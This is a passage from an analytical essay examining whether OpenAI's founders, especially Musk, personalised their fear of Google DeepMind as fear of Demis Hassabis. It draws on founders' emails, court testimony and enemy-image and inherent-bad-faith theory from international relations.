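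Altman did care who would be in charge of the alternative. A month later he suggested that five people govern the new lab: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He wanted to use AI for "individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future". So he seems to have feared that one company would control AI, and he wanted to choose trustworthy people to control it instead.

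In July 2017 Musk also judged China's intentions harshly, without naming any official, general or company head. He sent OpenAI's leaders a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course.

Brockman agreed completely, and replied that OpenAI should add a for-profit company in 2018 and later become a government project. Fear of China therefore supported the same kind of expansion as fear of Hassabis did. Musk may have treated DeepMind as one person simply because he knew its head, whereas China's AI programme had no single leader.

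In messages on 16 February 2018, Zilis told Musk that there was a "very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and she called this the only "non-negotiable net good action" she could see. She thought Musk could influence Hassabis directly, and that it would be irresponsible not to find a way to "slow or alter his path".

Zilis's appeal to Musk to slow Hassabis down is the clearest case in the record of treating a company as one person. Slowing him would help only if his choices decided where DeepMind went. It would do little to counter Google's money and computers, because Google Brain would carry on. Zilis may have exaggerated to persuade Musk, but she added afterwards that the matter had been "plaguing" her. Musk suggested a phone call and doubted that he could slow Hassabis "in a meaningful way".

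Others around Musk described the same problem without mentioning Hassabis. A couple of weeks earlier, Karpathy had written that it was unclear whether any company could catch up to "Google scale". He recommended joining OpenAI to Tesla because he saw nothing else that could reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". His concern would have been the same whoever ran DeepMind.

In late 2018, Musk described OpenAI's rival both as a company and as one person. In November, according to an email reproduced by The Verge Today, he told Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, that he no longer believed OpenAI could "muster the resources" to be a counterweight to "Google/Deepmind". He hoped that Tesla could "keep Google honest". A few weeks later he told OpenAI's leaders that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. He wanted to alarm them into acting, and had no such reason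 to alarm Newell. But the difference could also be accidental, since OpenAI's leaders had heard him talk about Hassabis for years.

Press accounts sometimes add the name of an individual rival afterwards. Digitpatrox's account of the November email says Musk gave up on OpenAI as a way "to beat Hassabis and DeepMind", but in the passage it quotes, he blames only a lack of resources and names no one at Google.

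Brockman's testimony is the best evidence that Musk's fear was personal from the start. He told the court that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated". He also described a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, where the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", a question about Hassabis's character rather than Google's computers.

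Brockman was a defendant, and it helped him if Musk looked obsessive. Still, Musk's emails from 2016 and 2018 fit Brockman's description, and I see little reason to doubt its outline. Musk's testimony complicates it, though, because he traced OpenAI's origins to his quarrel with Page. If Page was the main danger, Google would have remained about as dangerous with someone else at DeepMind.

One often quoted note deserves less weight because its author and date are uncertain. It discusses OpenAI's "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever", and its writer concludes that they have "gotta get there first". PC Gamer attributes the note to Altman without giving a reason, and guesses that it dates from 2016 to 2018. The note entered the court file on 6 January 2026 and has no other date. PC Gamer also suggests that "brain" might refer to neural chips, but the obvious meaning is Google Brain. The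 note reads more like a private journal or a record of a conversation than a message. Brockman kept a private journal, so he may have written it.

The note is poor evidence of personalization, whoever wrote it, because the writer wanted to beat a laboratory and "whatever" as well as a man.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to applying the substitution test themselves in September 2017, when Musk was asking for control of OpenAI. They wrote to him that he was worried Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", that they were worried too, and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They had put Musk in Hassabis's place and were still afraid. In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

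This is the best argument in the founders' correspondence against treating a company as one person. If nobody should have that much power, it matters much less whether Hassabis is evil, and replacing him with a better man does not solve the problem. Musk could have answered, correctly, that some people are still much more dangerous than others, but someone who wants the position himself is badly placed to judge which ones.

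### When Hassabis stepped aside

In August 2026 Google actually made part of the substitution. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis was becoming chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, its parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

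If Google's rivals had mainly feared Hassabis, the change of leader should have relieved them, but neither Nolan nor The Verge reports any reaction from Musk, Altman or Amodei. Even if one of them had said he felt safer, we couldn't have attributed that to the change of leader, because Google had other problems. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, had just left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had just left for Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". It blamed Google's slow and timid culture rather than the loss of particular people.

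Hayden Field, who covers AI for The Verge, thought this forecast went too far. Gemini 3 had led the other models for a few weeks only months earlier, and she thought Google could reach the state of the art again, though by catching up with other labs rather than leading them. Google still had its search business, products and data, none of which depended on who ran DeepMind, so a rival who feared Google for its resources had little reason to fear it less.

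The change may even have made some people more worried about Google. Nilay Patel, who interviewed Pichai for The Verge, described Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's departing chief scientist, as "moral leaders" who had kept the company from doing a lot of things. If Patel is right, an ordinary replacement would be more likely to misuse AGI than Hassabis was, and Hassabis's share of the alarm would be negative in the formula above.

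By then, Musk's alarm had already shifted to OpenAI. After it took the lead, he started a competitor and went to court to have Altman removed from its board. He had other reasons to be angry with Altman, whom he accused of betraying the charity Musk had funded, so this isn't a clean test either. But Musk came to see Page, Hassabis and Altman as dangers when they held leading positions in AI. They are very different men, so their characters probably don't fully explain his alarm.

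## The image of an enemy

A rival's position may shape how others picture his character. Scholars of international relations have studied this possibility since the 1950s, mostly using the concept of the "enemy image", a fixed picture of a rival as strong, hostile, calculating and centrally directed.

### Boulding's national images

The economist Kenneth Boulding started from a mathematical model of arms races in which each nation grows more hostile the more hostile the other is. In *National Images and International Systems* (1959), he objected that leaders react to their image of the other side's hostility rather than to the hostility itself. They build this image from past messages, and it may be wrong.

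Boulding described these images along several dimensions, including friendly to hostile and weak to strong. He proposed a grid that scored every nation's attitude to every other from −5 (very hostile) to 5 (very friendly). He expected most hostility to be mutual, but thought most nations believe their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies. He also suggested measuring hostility by analysing official messages, speeches and newspaper editorials. We can score the founders' emails in the same way, but only roughly, because lawyers selected most of them.

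Some of this carries over to AI labs. Boulding thought that lasting hostility is most common between neighbours that have done much to shape each other, and OpenAI's founders defined their lab against Google from the start. But he also thought that nations differ from firms because a nation occupies its territory exclusively, so it can usually expand only at another's expense, whereas two carmakers can both grow. If the first lab to build AGI could shut out all the others, AGI would be more like territory than like the car market. People who believed the first lab could do this had a reason to expect conflict with a rival even if they liked him.

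Boulding's account of where images come from applies less well here. He thought people absorb their picture of other nations in childhood, mostly from their families, which makes it very stable. Musk formed his picture of Hassabis as an adult, by dealing with him directly, so it should have been easier to change.

### Three judgements, five images

Ole Holsti applied Boulding's idea to a single statesman in *The belief system and national images* (1962), and during the Cold War the enemy image became the standard example. In *Beyond the enemy image and spiral model* (1995), Herrmann and Fischerkeller argued that psychological research relied too heavily on it, and proposed four more images. In Richard Herrmann's theory, an image follows from three judgements: how the other side's power compares with one's own, how its culture compares, and whether it presents a threat or an opportunity.

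| Image | Relative power | Cultural standing | Threat or opportunity | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Similar | Similar | Threat | Aggressive, calculating, run by a united leadership |
| Ally | Similar | Similar | Opportunity to cooperate | Well-meaning and reasonable |
| Imperialist | Greater | Higher | Threat | Out to dominate and exploit others |
| Colony | Smaller | Lower | Opportunity to control | Childlike, in need of guidance |
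| Degenerate | Similar or greater | Lower | Opportunity to exploit | Rich but undisciplined and in decline |

If the theory is right, the enemy image comes partly from the relationship between the rivals. Someone who feels threatened by an equally strong and sophisticated rival will tend to see its leaders as scheming aggressors, even if they are not.

For AI labs, the closest thing to cultural standing is probably scientific sophistication. Musk thought DeepMind was highly sophisticated and a threat, but he also thought it was much stronger than OpenAI. On the day OpenAI launched, he told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". In Herrmann's scheme, a threatening rival that is stronger and at least as sophisticated is closer to an imperialist than an enemy. Musk's description of OpenAI as a counterweight to a power that would otherwise dominate everyone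 also fits the imperialist image. The two images overlap a good deal, since people who hold either one believe the rival has hostile aims, but those who see an imperialist are more likely to think of themselves as a resistance movement.

### Do people fill in the rest?

The theory explains little unless people hold these judgements together. Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997), in *Images in International Relations*, ran experiments on the enemy, ally, colony and degenerate images. They tested whether the parts of each image went together in people's minds, whether the whole image affected how people interpreted new information, and whether it led them to choose particular policies.

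For three of the four images, participants who accepted one part tended to assume the others, even if they had little experience of analysing foreign affairs. For the enemy image, participants' feelings and beliefs about the other country together also predicted the policies they chose. But Herrmann and colleagues didn't include the imperialist image, which fits Musk's position best.

Castano, Bonacossa and Gries, in *National images as integrated schemas*, tested the filling-in more directly. They flashed adjectives suited to an enemy, an ally or a dependent country, too briefly for participants to notice. Participants then rated a country on a scale covering the whole image, and their ratings matched the adjectives. In a second experiment, images produced this way also affected which foreign policies people preferred. Other researchers have failed to repeat many findings from this kind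 of priming, so these results deserve some caution.

Another experiment, *Images and policy preferences* (1997), put people into a simulated international conflict. The experimenter led some of them to see the relationship as historically hostile, and these participants had more negative attitudes to their opponents and chose more aggressive policies. Because the experimenter created the hostile image, it was a cause of the aggressive choices and not just an excuse for them. But the participants had nothing at stake and had not known their opponents for long.

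A more recent survey gives a reason to doubt that all the parts of the enemy image belong together. Reinhard, Gianiodis and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived rivalry in intergroup conflict*, analysed answers that 307 Jewish Israelis gave in 2019 to questions about Iran. One of the four statements originally in the enemy-image scale was that Iran had a strict, well-organised authority structure. Answers to it fitted so poorly with the others that the researchers dropped it. In this sample, people who thought Iran's aims were harmful weren't reliably more likely to think it was tightly run. So we can't assume that a founder who thought Hassabis was malicious also thought DeepMind did whatever Hassabis wanted.

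Reinhard and colleagues also separated enemies from rivals. They define a rival as a familiar opponent one has competed against repeatedly. People can badly want to beat a rival without thinking him wicked. Those who saw Iran as a rival tended to see it as an enemy too, but the correlation was only 0.42. They were also more likely to support escalating the conflict, even after the researchers controlled for the enemy image, perceived threat and political views. In the same analysis, the enemy image itself no longer made a difference. The effect of rivalry was small, as adding it raised the share of variation explained from 30.5 to 32.7 percent, but it suggests that founders could have escalated a conflict without holding an enemy image. When Musk compared the two labs to teams in the Super Bowl and the Puppy Bowl, he was describing a rival.

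### What the founders said about Hassabis

*The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) defines an enemy image as an overly stereotyped view of another group that exaggerates its bad qualities. To tell whether Musk's view of Hassabis fits that definition, we would have to know what Hassabis was really like. It is easier to check each remark for the four features (strong, hostile, calculating, centrally directed) and to ask whether it might have been a joke or a disagreement about AI.

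Musk's complaint in February 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" has at least two of the features. He thought DeepMind was strong, and he attributed a hostile aim to it with the words "rule the world". "One mind" may mean that Hassabis directed everything, but it could also mean a single AI system or project. The phrase doesn't suggest scheming.

Hassabis did hold a view somewhat like this. A *Book review* of Mallaby's history quotes passages that describe him as believing the best chance of making AI safe was a "singleton", a single project that develops AGI with no serious competitor. He imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project. Musk had good reason to know about this, because he had heard the plans at a meeting of DeepMind's safety board.

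OpenAI's founders had the opposite theory. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a statement for a fact-checker at *Wired*, arguing that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk approved it. The "one mind" remark therefore mainly reflects a disagreement about whether one project or many should build AGI, though Musk put it in hostile terms. Hassabis wanted to avoid a race, and Musk described this as a wish to rule. Still, Musk had a point, because a project without competitors would have enormous power whatever its founder intended.

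Of all the remarks, the one most directly about a rival's character is Musk's question at a dinner, as Brockman remembered it, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" But someone already convinced that Hassabis was evil wouldn't need to ask, unless he was inviting the others to agree. Musk may also have wanted to liven up the conversation. Brockman was recalling the dinner about a decade later, and his testimony as Digitpatrox reports it doesn't include anyone's answer. The question shows that Musk was considering whether Hassabis was evil, but it is weak evidence that he had decided so.

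The *Book review* also quotes Mallaby as writing that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius because one of Hassabis's old computer games had that title. Hassabis's studio released *Evil Genius* in 2004. Players run the island base of a James Bond-style villain and try to take over the world.

Making a game about a villain is very weak evidence that Hassabis was a would-be tyrant. A fact should make us more suspicious only if it is more likely to be true of a guilty person than an innocent one, and plenty of harmless people make games about villains. Suppose would-be tyrants were twice as likely as other game designers to make one. Someone who had put the chance that Hassabis was a would-be tyrant at 1 percent should then raise it to about 2 percent.

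The argument is so bad that it was probably a joke, or an insult that Musk enjoyed repeating. The summary is Mallaby's, and he seems to be making fun of the argument. If Musk was serious, it would be the best example of an enemy image in the record, because he would have treated a harmless fact from Hassabis's past as a sign of Hassabis's true intentions.

Zilis's rumours are more serious, and her messages come closest to a real enemy image. Besides the meetings without phones in a London coffee shop, she told Musk in 2018 that some DeepMind staff used private messages on Twitter because they didn't trust Hassabis "not to spy on their email and gchat". A leader who spied on his own staff would be both hostile and calculating. But Zilis had already urged Musk to slow Hassabis down, and her rumours came from Altman and others, some of whom were competing with DeepMind.

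But the rumours fit only part of that image, since they describe a lab that Hassabis didn't fully control. A less sinister explanation is that staff may have wanted to keep sensitive discussions from Google, which owned DeepMind and ran Gmail and its chat service. According to Mallaby, there was considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. The rumours may also have been true, in which case Zilis's alarm was based on evidence and she had learned something unpleasant about Hassabis.

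Harsh words from Musk are weaker evidence of lasting hostility than they would be from a more restrained writer. In September 2016, when Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing power in return for promoting its products, he wrote in an email that the terms made him "feel nauseous" and were exactly what he would expect from Microsoft. That email would look like proof of an enemy image if he had then broken off all dealings with Microsoft, but he accepted the offer once Microsoft dropped the promotional terms.

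Musk recognised Hassabis's ability early on and invested in DeepMind, but according to the *Book review*, he turned against Hassabis in 2014, after trying to buy DeepMind and losing to Google. In Herrmann's terms, DeepMind had gone from an opportunity to a threat, and Musk's picture of its founder changed accordingly. Wounded pride or a sensible worry about Google, which now owned the lab, would explain the change just as well.

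### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk also feared the people Hassabis worked for. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Musk as obsessed with the idea that Hassabis "and his corporate bosses" would dominate AI. Of those bosses, Musk knew Page best. They had been close friends, and Musk has said he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk with him about AI safety late into the night.

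*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony about his quarrel with Page. Musk said that Page had predicted AI would bring about a utopia, and that Page called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist") when he raised the risks. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word in the 1970s to criticize people who discount the suffering of animals merely because they aren't human. By Musk's account, Page applied it to people who prefer humans to digital minds.

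According to a longer account in The New York Times, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed.

Page may have meant what he said, since serious people have defended this extreme view. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants and would eventually take our place, and he welcomed this.

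If Page openly wanted an outcome that Musk thought would be the end of humanity, Musk's fear of him was a response to a stated aim. Musk could fear him without assuming that he had hidden motives, or that he was cruel or hungry for power. People who hold an enemy image believe that the other side is lying about its good intentions, but Musk was afraid because he believed Page meant what he said.

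Musk is the main source for this, and he had a lawsuit to win. But Max Tegmark, a physicist who was at the party where Musk and Page argued, also wrote that Page used the word, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, published years before the lawsuit. Tegmark isn't a neutral witness, since Musk had donated $10 million to the institute he runs, but he had no obvious reason to invent it. Musk also told the court that he and Altman had wanted to keep AI away "from the bad guys", which sounds much more like an enemy image than anything in his account of Page's argument.

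Musk testified that his conversation with Page took place in 2015, while his biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013. If Isaacson is right, Musk already knew Page's views when he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, which may explain why he tried. If it was 2015, Musk had already turned against Hassabis, so his disagreement with Page can't have been the original reason. Both dates could also be right, because the two were friends who talked about AI late into the night and probably had this argument more than once.

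A remark at a party is also weak evidence of a plan. Page may have been teasing Musk or defending a position for fun. He may have believed that digital minds would be worthy successors without intending to help create them. A reasonable listener would have become more worried about Page without being certain of what he would do, and would have tried to find out whether he still held the view in a more serious conversation.

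Even if Page meant everything he said, that is not evidence about Hassabis, who wanted a single project because he thought it would be safer. Musk could reasonably fear DeepMind because Page might overrule Hassabis. But in that case Hassabis might have helped prevent what Musk feared, so Musk had a reason to hope that Hassabis would win his arguments with Google.

### Respect for a rival

Musk followed his "one mind" remark by writing that DeepMind was making progress, "and well they should, given the talent level over there". This praise is poor evidence against an enemy image, because people who hold one think their enemy is strong. It does rule out contempt, which Musk showed for Jeff Bezos. He called Bezos's rocket company "hopelessly behind SpaceX and getting worse" in the same email in which he gave OpenAI no chance against Google. He saw competitors differently, roughly according to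 how strong he thought they were.

Brockman's attitude is better counter-evidence. On 22 November 2015, while drafting OpenAI's announcement, he told Musk that he hoped they would "enter the field as a neutral group", collaborate widely, and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company. He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution, so his neutrality was partly a recruiting strategy. Even so, someone who saw DeepMind as an enemy would have been unlikely to choose that strategy.

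The neutral tone didn't last. On 11 December, after the rumours of DeepMind's counteroffers, Altman reported that the new staff were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told them the same afternoon that "we have right on our side". They already saw the competition for researchers as a moral contest before OpenAI had done any research.

Yet three weeks later they took an argument from Hassabis seriously. In his email of January 2016, he congratulated Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then warned that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruiting. Musk answered, "Yup." If the founders had held a fixed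 enemy image, they would probably have dismissed the warning as Google protecting its lead.

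## The inherent bad faith model

In political science, a person with an inherent bad faith model of a rival believes that the rival is hostile by nature, and so reads his friendly acts as tricks or signs of weakness. This belief can last for years because nothing the rival does counts against it. OpenAI's founders took an argument from Hassabis seriously in January 2016, which is some evidence that their view of him wasn't this fixed, though they could have accepted the argument without thinking any better of him.

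### Holsti's study of John Foster Dulles

The concept comes from a study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles was a devout Presbyterian who thought Soviet communism was evil as well as dangerous. In *The belief system and national images*, Ole Holsti distinguished Dulles's belief system, his complete view of the world, from his image of the Soviet Union, which was one part of it. Holsti wanted to know how Dulles's general beliefs affected the way he interpreted new information about the Soviets.

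Holsti worked through 434 documents from Dulles's years in office, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He reduced what Dulles had said about the Soviet Union to 3,584 short assertions and scored each on one of four scales:

- Hostility: how friendly or hostile Soviet policy was.
- Strength: how strong or weak the Soviet Union was.
- Success: how well or badly its policies were going.
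- General evaluation: how good or bad it was overall.

He then averaged the scores over successive periods and checked which rose and fell together. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. His general evaluation of the country stayed very low and hardly correlated with how hostile he thought its policy was.

Holsti inferred that Dulles read conciliation as weakness, because his overall opinion of the Soviet Union did not improve when its behaviour became friendlier. Dulles seems to have thought that the Soviets behaved better only when they had no choice, which was a reason to keep up the pressure. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed this to a labour shortage and suggested that the men would do less harm standing guard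 than making atomic bombs. He would presumably have seen an increase as a threat too.

Holsti took the phrase "inherent bad faith" from Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and later, like Dulles, secretary of state. In *The "Inherent Bad Faith Model" Reconsidered* (1981), Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr compared Dulles with Kissinger and President John F. Kennedy. They found the closed pattern most clearly in Dulles and least in Kissinger, whose general opinion of the Soviet Union improved when he thought its policy had become less hostile. So an American official could spend years opposing the Soviet Union without reasoning as Dulles did. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet government Kissinger dealt with wanted arms control agreements, so he may have had more friendly behaviour to respond to.

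### What public speeches can show

Holsti measured what Dulles said in public, and Dulles had reasons to say it whether or not he believed it. He needed Congress to pay for American forces, and he needed European allies to keep rearming. If he had announced that Moscow was becoming friendlier, both might have done less.

In private he was more flexible. In September 1953 he suggested to President Eisenhower that the United States and the Soviet Union might both withdraw forces from Europe as part of a broad effort to reduce tension. He probably would not have proposed a bargain that depended on Soviet cooperation if he had thought every Soviet concession was a trick.

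Dulles's vanity could also explain Holsti's correlations. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* examines three cases, including the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death in 1953. In public, Dulles tended to take credit for good outcomes and blame bad ones on things beyond his control. A secretary of state who wants credit for a policy of pressure will naturally say the Soviets are being nicer because they are failing, and he can say so even if he privately thinks they have changed.

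Dulles did eventually change his mind, according to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*. He and Eisenhower took until 1956, three years after Stalin's death, to alter their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, despite the changes there in the meantime. That was slow, but if no evidence could have moved Dulles, he would not have altered his view even then, so he looks more stubborn than completely closed-minded.

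The statistics also have limits. Dulles was in office for a little over six years, so even half-yearly averages give only about a dozen data points. And the correlation between Soviet friendliness and Soviet weakness in his speeches might reflect accurate observation, since governments often make concessions when they are in trouble.

These criticisms weaken Holsti's conclusion about Dulles more than the concept itself. We have private emails from the founders, which are better evidence of belief than speeches, but far too few to calculate correlations. So it makes more sense to take the friendly acts one at a time and ask whether the founders knew of each one and how they interpreted it.

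### Ordinary distrust and a closed mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between ordinary distrust and bad faith exact. It is easiest to use with odds. A founder who is 80 percent sure that a rival is hostile gives odds of 4 to 1. When the rival does something friendly, the founder multiplies those odds by

P(friendly act | hostile rival) / P(friendly act | benign rival).

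If he thinks a benign rival is four times as likely to do such a thing as a hostile one, he multiplies the odds by 1/4. They fall to 1 to 1, and his belief that the rival is hostile falls to 50 percent. If he thinks a hostile rival is just as likely to do it, he multiplies by 1, and his belief stays at 80 percent. He may even think a hostile rival is more likely to do it, because it looks like a trick, and then the kind act makes him more suspicious.

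| How the founder reads a friendly act | Belief in hostility before | After one act | After three acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times likelier from a benign rival | 80% | 50% | 6% |
| Equally likely from either | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Twice as likely from a hostile rival | 80% | 89% | 97% |

(The last column assumes that each act is independent evidence. Three polite emails in a week are not.)

Ordinary distrust can be much stronger than this and still yield to evidence. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a rival is hostile, and the rival then does something friendly that a benign rival would be four times as likely to do as a hostile one. He will still be 96 percent sure. After four such acts, he will be only 28 percent sure. An observer who saw only his response to the first act would have thought him as closed to evidence as Dulles.

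Most rivals do both friendly and hostile things, so the bad faith model makes people more distrustful over time instead of just preserving their distrust. Suppose two people are each 80 percent sure that a rival is hostile. Suppose also that hostile acts are four times as likely from a hostile rival, and friendly acts four times as likely from a friendly one. After three acts of each kind, the person who counts them all will still be 80 percent sure, while the person who counts only the hostile ones will be 99.6 percent sure.

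But it is often right to ignore a friendly act. A kind message takes almost no effort, so a hostile rival might well send one. A friendly act is better evidence when the rival gives up something he would need if he were hostile, such as control over his own company. Dismissing even acts like that is the sign of a closed mind.

A friendly act is also weaker evidence of good faith when the rival is good at deception. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* pointed out that Hassabis is a champion player of Diplomacy, a board game that people win by making alliances and breaking them at the right moment. The commenter didn't think this made him a bad person, but did think it made his public statements a less reliable guide to his real views. That is fair up to a point, but taken further, the same argument could be used to discount everything Hassabis ever said, since a good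 enough liar would have said the same.

Finally, a founder who never hears of a friendly act also stays at 80 percent, simply because he lacks information. His belief is the same as that of a founder who heard of the act and dismissed it.

### Hassabis's warning about open-sourcing

OpenAI's founders certainly knew of one approach from Hassabis, his email to Musk of 2 January 2016. The full message, in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), is friendly. Hassabis sent New Year's wishes to Musk's wife and sons. After his warning about open-source AI, he wrote that he would be "interested to hear your counter-arguments". He also linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

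In the reply that Musk endorsed, Sutskever summarized the essay fairly. The essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than people. If that happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" build the unsafe kind. For this reason, Sutskever wanted OpenAI to share less later on.

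They therefore judged the argument on its merits. They don't seem to have treated it as evidence about Hassabis, good or bad, since neither Musk nor Sutskever mentioned him. The thread also contains no reply to him, though Musk may have sent one separately.

The email should have counted slightly in Hassabis's favour. If OpenAI published its research, DeepMind could use it for free, and with Google's computers it could use it better than almost anyone. Two years later, Karpathy warned Musk that a lab doing open research without the money to compete might be helping Google. So Hassabis was asking a competitor to stop giving away something useful to DeepMind. But OpenAI's openness also helped it recruit scientists whom DeepMind wanted, as Sutskever admitted in the same reply, and Hassabis could have had that in mind. If a benign rival was one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to send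 the email, a founder who was 80 percent sure that Hassabis was hostile should have become about 73 percent sure.

Seven weeks later Musk wrote to Brockman that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress". This doesn't prove that he had dismissed the email. A fall from 80 to 73 percent would hardly have been noticeable, and AlphaGo's victory over a professional player, announced during those seven weeks, had given him a good reason to worry more about DeepMind's capability.

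OpenAI first published the exchange in March 2024, in response to Musk's first lawsuit. The sender's name was blacked out, so readers could not have used it to judge Musk's view of Hassabis. The name became public later, through the trial. OpenAI published the exchange to show that Musk had accepted less openness, and Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quoted Sutskever's reply as evidence of this.

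### Project Mario

Hassabis had wanted some outside check on Google's use of AI since before OpenAI existed. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and his co-founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Musk knew about this because he attended the board's only meeting, at SpaceX in 2015. Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless and that Google had no intention of limiting its own power.

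That was a reasonable conclusion about Google, which never convened the board again. It would have been less reasonable about Hassabis, who had asked for the board that Google neglected.

After that meeting, DeepMind's founders tried to get something stronger. According to Mallaby's history, they negotiated secretly with Google from 2015 to 2019, in talks they called Project Mario. They wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", with a duty to the world as well as to its owner. One plan, known as 3-3-3, would have given it a board with three directors from DeepMind, three from Google and three independent ones. Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support DeepMind's independence, but Google never agreed. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal revealed the negotiations and reported that DeepMind had told its staff only the month before that the talks had ended.

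Hassabis's attempt to gain independence from Google was not clearly a friendly act. Google was the one body that could overrule him in 2016, so a would-be dictator would also have wanted to get away from it. The attempt alone is therefore weak evidence about his motives.

The proposed board is better evidence. Hassabis's side would have held three of the nine votes, so it would have needed support from Google or the independent directors to win a contested vote, and those two groups together could have outvoted it. A man who wanted to rule would be unlikely to ask for this, unless he expected to choose the independent directors himself. Their independence would have depended heavily on who could appoint and remove them.

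Musk wanted more control over OpenAI at the start than Hassabis was asking for over DeepMind. In an email of 13 September 2017, Musk proposed that his investment round should appoint four directors, against three for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said he expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people and his own influence to shrink to about 25 percent, which he called his minimum, and he may have meant this.

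If a three-three-three board was three times as likely to come from a man who wanted to share control as from one who didn't, a founder who was 80 percent sure that Hassabis was dangerous should have been only 57 percent sure after learning of it. That is a substantial drop, but the founder would still have had reason to worry.

There is no sign that Musk knew about Hassabis's negotiations with Google before he wrote, in December 2018, that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. Hassabis couldn't easily have told him, since the negotiations were secret and Musk was by then connected with two competitors, OpenAI and Tesla. Musk's failure to take account of this evidence, the most important in Hassabis's favour, is therefore better explained by ignorance of it than by a closed mind. The secrecy also gives some support to an innocent explanation of the rumours Zilis passed on in 2018 about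 private messages and meetings without phones, because people at DeepMind had something to hide from Google, although in her version they were hiding it from Hassabis.

Hoffman did know about Project Mario. He had also been at the SpaceX meeting, and by March 2019 he sat on OpenAI's board. It is not known whether he told Musk or Altman about the project, and he may have promised not to. But his pledge is still informative, because he had seen both labs from the inside, had no obvious reason to flatter Hassabis, and was willing to spend $1 billion to make DeepMind more independent of Google. If insiders had clear evidence that Hassabis was a would-be tyrant, Hoffman should have been one of the first to notice.

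Hassabis was still asking for outside oversight in 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his proposal for an industry-funded body, staffed by technical experts and accountable to the US government. He stressed that future models from the major labs would be dangerous, as well as open-source ones, so he was asking for a check on Google too. A suspicious rival could reply that Google was behind at the time and would gain if a regulator slowed the leaders down. Proposing regulation is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up seats on a board.

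He gave up more that August, when he handed over day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he did this to concentrate on the future of AGI, just as Google's leaders were signalling that it was within reach. That would be an odd time to hand over the lab if he had spent sixteen years waiting to seize control of AGI. But he stayed on as its chairman, and Google's recent troubles may have left him less choice than the announcement implied. Musk couldn't have known any of this in 2018, but it does make his fear look less accurate in hindsight.

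### Hassabis's hope for a single project

Hassabis hoped that a single project would build AGI, which was close to what Musk feared. The plan was never very definite. In a passage quoted by the *Book review*, Mallaby says that it came up in conversation from time to time, and compares it partly to the hidden space station in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*. Hassabis identified strongly with the novel's hero, a gifted boy whom the military trains to save humanity from aliens.

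So Musk was right that Hassabis favoured one project over many. A founder who thought a single project would be dangerous whoever ran it had no reason to be reassured by Hassabis's good intentions. He might even have worried more about a sincere rival than a cynical one, since the sincere one would be harder to dissuade.

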